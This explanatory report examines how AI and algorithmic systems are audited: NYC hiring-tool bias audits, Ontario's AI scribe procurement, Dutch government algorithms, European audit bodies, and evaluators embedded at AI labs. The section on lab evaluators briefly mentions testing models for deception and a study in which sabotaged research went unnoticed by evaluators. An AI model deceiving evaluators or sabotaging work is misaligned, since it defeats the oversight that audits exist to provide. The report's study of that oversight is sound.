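Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the reported ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.8, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the true selection rate for women could be from 27% to 60%, depending on how many of the 50 were selected, and the ratio could be from 0.53 to 1.2. By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed the same mix as among the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

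Some audits contained no information about real applicants. The law allows "test data" when an employer has too little data of its own, and 16% of the audit reports used it. In at least one case, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so every group was likely to score about equally well no matter how the tool worked. Employers can also rely on data pooled from other companies, and readers often could not tell how much of it came from the employer itself.

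The records were also hard to follow over time. Some employers and auditors overwrote the 2023 audit by posting the 2024 one at the same web address, much as US agencies overwrote answers in the federal inventories. Without a version number for the tool, readers could not tell whether a different ratio meant the vendor had changed the software. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive with a permanent address for each year's audit.

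### How the state Comptroller tested the city's enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforces its AI hiring law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

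Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. The violations are only potential, and one company may account for several of them, so the figure doesn't mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. Timko and Schmidt's consultancy, DCI, carries out bias audits, so it has a commercial interest in stricter enforcement.

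The result is also limited because the department took its 32 companies from publications by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers that had published audits. The comparison is good evidence that the department read the documents poorly, but it provides no evidence about employers that should have published an audit and did not.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers. The Comptroller's staff tested this by calling in complaints to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The method resembles a seeded error, because the auditors knew what should have happened to each call. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but a lack of complaints is poor evidence of compliance if most complaints never reach the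 department.

DLA Piper adds that the department had not used its own formal workbook for investigations or consulted the city's technology office. The department has agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better routing of complaints and closer review of bias audits. Citing limited resources, it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations in the Comptroller's audit. Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller considers such investigations lawful, though rarely used. Unless the department uses them more, null compliance will remain a problem even if every complaint is routed correctly.

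City & State (2026) reported in August that the Comptroller had found progress since a 2023 audit of how city agencies govern AI, but that the city also still lacked a complete inventory of its AI tools. Without one, an auditor cannot draw a random sample of all the city's tools.

### Ontario's approved medical scribes

In Ontario, the evidence of errors was already in the buyer's files. The Auditor General of Ontario examined how Supply Ontario chose the 20 vendors of AI scribes that health-care providers can buy from under a provincial arrangement. Vendors first declared that they met certain requirements. Evaluators then scored them out of 530 points:

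| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average for the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Accuracy of medical notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Independent report on security controls | 20 | 4% | 7 |
| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 2% | 3 |
| Controls against bias | 10 | 2% | 6 |

A vendor needed 371 points in total to qualify, with no minimum for any single criterion. It could have scored nothing for accuracy and still reached 510, but would have needed full marks for everything else if it scored nothing for its presence in Ontario.

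Supply Ontario disagreed that it should give more weight to accuracy, security and bias, arguing that the mandatory and scored requirements together were appropriate. Counting both stages is fair, but in the mandatory stage vendors only had to attest that they complied. The agency did agree to set minimum scores in future.

For the accuracy test, Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two simulated recordings of consultations. Medical professionals then compared the notes with the recordings. The Auditor General did not repeat the test but read the evaluators' comments and compared the vendors' other claims with the documents they had submitted:

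| Subject | What vendors stated | What the test or the files revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of notes | The system produces comprehensive notes | 9 of 20 systems invented information, 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, and 17 missed key details about mental health in at least one note |
| Security | The vendor keeps the necessary reports | 11 vendors submitted no independent security report or certificate, and 5 submitted no threat or privacy assessments |
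| Location of data | Data stays in Canada | Supply Ontario had asked for no supporting evidence |
| Bias | The vendor has processes to reduce it | Supply Ontario had asked for no test results |

Some of the invented information could have affected treatment. One note included "no masses found", although nobody had discussed this in the recording. Other notes contained invented referrals for therapy or orders for blood tests.

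Two recordings can show that a system makes serious errors, but not how often it makes them. A system that gets the drug wrong in one note in ten would still get it right for both recordings 81% of the time, so the eight systems that recorded the right drugs may not be much safer than the other twelve.

The test may also have been too easy to pass. Vendors produced the notes without anyone watching and signed a statement that they had not edited them. A vendor could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. If a system makes an error half the time, three attempts would produce at least one correct note seven times in eight. The Auditor General describes this as a risk and does not accuse any vendor of it. Supply Ontario has said it will consider live demonstrations and will require the results of bias tests. Its current contracts also require annual security reports.

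The same report covers a face recognition service that will let residents prove their identity online. The vendor's 2022 test report described its group of 214 people as "too small". A 2023 test of whether the service could detect fake faces included only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. The ministry in charge had both reports and challenged neither. It has since told the auditor that the rollout includes testing with diverse users and an in-person alternative, but the auditor has not yet verified this.

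The ministry's logs of AI use by its staff recorded which AI websites people visited and how much data they sent, but not what the data was. Between April and August 2025, 12,000 staff visited about 400 such sites, and a security tool rated roughly 60% of the sites as unsafe. An investigator could learn from these logs that somebody had sent a large file to a site rated unsafe, but not whether the file contained residents' health card numbers.

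### Nine Dutch government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the Dutch central government, examined individual algorithms and reported in *Understanding algorithms* (2021) that they were not black boxes and that auditors could analyse them. The government had no common set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Court developed one with the help of many public bodies.

The Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) then applied these requirements to nine algorithms, each from a different organisation. Its full report in Dutch, *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), explains the method. The requirements cover governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, IT management, and ethics. For each topic, the Court had listed the main risks and questions to ask about them. Auditors answered and scored the questions to judge how well the organisation was limiting those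 risks.

The Court picked algorithms that were in use, had a large effect on people or businesses, and seemed likely to have problems. It therefore warns against drawing conclusions about the whole government from the results, which the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) summarises:

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Met the requirements? | A problem the Court named |
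|---|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Helps decide who is medically fit to drive | Yes | None |
| Judicial collection agency | Matches traffic fines to number plates | Yes | None |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Flags welfare payments for municipalities to check | Yes | None |
| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photos | No | Could not verify for itself that the software judged photos correctly |
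| Directorate-General for Migration | Searches for people who are already registered | No | Outsourced the work without agreeing who was responsible for what |
| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | No | Did not check for bias |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Assesses the risk of applications for COVID-19 business support | No | Weak IT controls |
| Benefits department | Helps assess applications for rent benefit | No | Weak IT controls |
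| Social Insurance Bank | Helps assess state pension applications | No | Weak IT controls |

Both technically complex systems, the photo checker and the police system, fell short, but so did four of the seven simple ones. Even a decision tree that anyone can read may be unsafe if the wrong person can alter it. Technical complexity was therefore not the main difference between the systems that fell short and those that did not.

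Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. This weakens any audit trail they keep. If an entry shows that somebody changed a rule through a shared account, an investigator can't work out who it could have been without a list of the people who had access.

The state secretary for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings. The Court found the replies from the police and the migration service particularly worrying because they seemed to conflict with that promise. The police kept using their system, which dated from 2015, for another three and a half years. The Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* states that, after their own evaluation, the police decided to phase it out from 1 December 2025. It is unclear whether the Court's audit influenced that decision.

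Stopping an algorithm can also do harm. When the Social Insurance Bank switched off one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

Seventy organisations told the Netherlands Court of Audit about 433 AI systems that they used or had used, according to its *Focus on AI in central government* (2024). Only 5% of the systems were in the public register, and the organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of them. The organisations also had an incentive to classify systems as low risk, so an auditor who chose cases by those ratings could miss some of the worst ones. The Court now examines three algorithms in its annual audit, according to the *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a letter to the Dutch lower house (Tweede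 Kamer), so it can cover only a small part of what is in use.

*Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (Dutch News, February 2026) described more faults in Dutch government algorithms, this time in tools the probation service used to judge whether prisoners were likely to reoffend.

### How European governments measure success

The Dutch audit covered individual systems in one country, while EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) compares how governments prepare for and manage AI. EUROSAI is the association of Europe's national audit bodies, and twelve of them, led by Israel's, took part between May 2024 and December 2025. They worked through more than 92 questions on nine topics, such as strategy, budgets, security and government projects.

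Many of the countries reported that AI had made government work more productive. But their projects did not consistently include monitoring and evaluation, and they often measured success mainly by efficiency, with less attention to service quality, model performance and risk. EUROSAI concludes that governments are introducing AI faster than they can prove or compare its effects.

A hospital might measure NoteAssist's efficiency by the minutes a clinician saves per visit. That number would stay the same if the drafts began to leave out scans, and it would improve if clinicians stopped checking the drafts. If the hospital tracked only time saved, its results could therefore improve while patients became less safe.

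All twelve countries had a body responsible for overseeing AI, but only about half had published guidelines. Not every audit body could get an answer to every question, and countries defined and measured things differently, so the comparison is better evidence that weak monitoring is common than of how any particular country performs.

### Access and records that auditors lack

Auditors of hiring tools often can't get the evidence they need. Groves and colleagues interviewed people in the industry for a 2024 companion study to *Null Compliance*. The auditors among them said they had trouble getting data, as Gerchick and colleagues report, and worried that the law's vague wording would let companies choose the data that made them look best.

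Part of the difficulty is that the law applies to employers, most of whom rent their tools from vendors outside the city's jurisdiction. Wright and colleagues point out that employers and the auditors they hire typically lack direct access to the vendor's training data or the inner workings of its software. An auditor can calculate a ratio from the tool's results but may be unable to find out why it is low.

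The interviews also give a reason to distrust the published ratios. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that, in their experience, many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a system covered by the law and then declined to publish the audit. Outsiders cannot check these statements because the unpublished audits belong to the clients. Auditors may also benefit if people believe more auditing is needed. But their statements are consistent with Wright and colleagues finding very few low ratios in public.

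An auditor is in a weak position when its client chooses it, pays it and decides what to publish. Wright and colleagues cite research on air pollution that found false data from both regulated companies and outside auditors. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that one auditor of hiring tools declared that tools had "passed" even when the race or sex of most applicants was missing. They found no published audit from that firm in which a tool had failed.

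### Evaluators inside AI companies

Developers of the most capable models have recently begun to let some evaluators work inside their companies. The arrangements differ in what the evaluators can see and how freely they can report it.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR would have access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

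OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers four organisations: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception) and Goodfire (which studies models' internal workings). Each has agreed the scope of its assessment with OpenAI and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

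This kind of access could let an evaluator inside the company check some things that outsiders cannot, such as whether customers are using the model described in the system card. Abraham and Bucknall could not check this from outside. But evaluators with access can still miss problems, as Shenoy and colleagues found with sabotaged research.

The publishing terms also affect how much a reader can conclude from a report with no serious findings. A problem may have been outside the agreed scope, or in a passage the company redacted. A report would be more useful if the evaluator stated what it asked to see and whether the company refused. If publication is delayed, the company may have replaced the model by the time the findings appear.

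A third arrangement involves more companies, but its terms are less clear. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so any auditors who start work in December will have to choose their own criteria at first. The commitments are voluntary, so what the auditors can see and publish will presumably depend on their contracts.

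### Auditing the process or the performance

Standards for internal controls tend to lead to audits of process, which examine how an organisation builds, approves, protects and monitors a system. An audit of performance measures what the system does, ideally by comparing its outputs with the right answers. However, public auditors also call any review of how well a government body works a "performance audit". Ontario's report has that label, although much of it concerns process.

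The Ontario case is also the best argument for testing performance. Vendors had declared that their notes were comprehensive, but 12 of the 20 systems recorded the wrong drug, and an auditor might not have discovered this by reading the vendors' policies. Such errors can harm patients even when a vendor's policies are good.

A performance measure is useful only if it fits the question being asked. New York's impact ratio measures only one property of a tool's performance, and a tool that selects people at random can score very well on it. The ratio also depends on data that the employer or vendor supplies.

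One reason to audit process is that test results go out of date quickly. A test describes one version of a system on one set of inputs, and the vendor may release a new version the following week. If an auditor establishes that the vendor tests every update on realistic consultations and withholds those that fail, that gives some reason to trust the next version too. Process audits are also more practical when the right answer is unknown or the harm is rare. Ruling out a rare fault in NoteAssist would take thousands of clean drafts, but an auditor could find out in an afternoon that nobody is responsible for investigating complaints about the system.

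A process audit can also show an organisation what to fix. The Dutch identity office learned that it could not check its photo software itself and had not agreed with its supplier who was responsible for what. An error rate alone would not have revealed either problem. But the Court's scores measure how well organisations limit risks, so even the three algorithms that met every requirement may have made many mistakes.

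During the pandemic, the Netherlands Enterprise Agency used an algorithm to rate the risk of applications for business support. It automatically approved those rated low risk and sent the others to an official. A process audit could confirm that the high-risk applications reached an official. To find out whether the low-risk ratings were sound, someone would have to check a random sample of the automatic approvals to see whether those businesses were entitled to the money.

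The two kinds of audit work best when an auditor uses one to direct the other. The Comptroller's staff in New York examined how the city was supposed to handle complaints, then made calls to see whether it followed those procedures. An auditor at the hospital could start with the committee's condition that clinicians review every draft, find out which clinics have the least time for review, and plant the first faulty drafts there.
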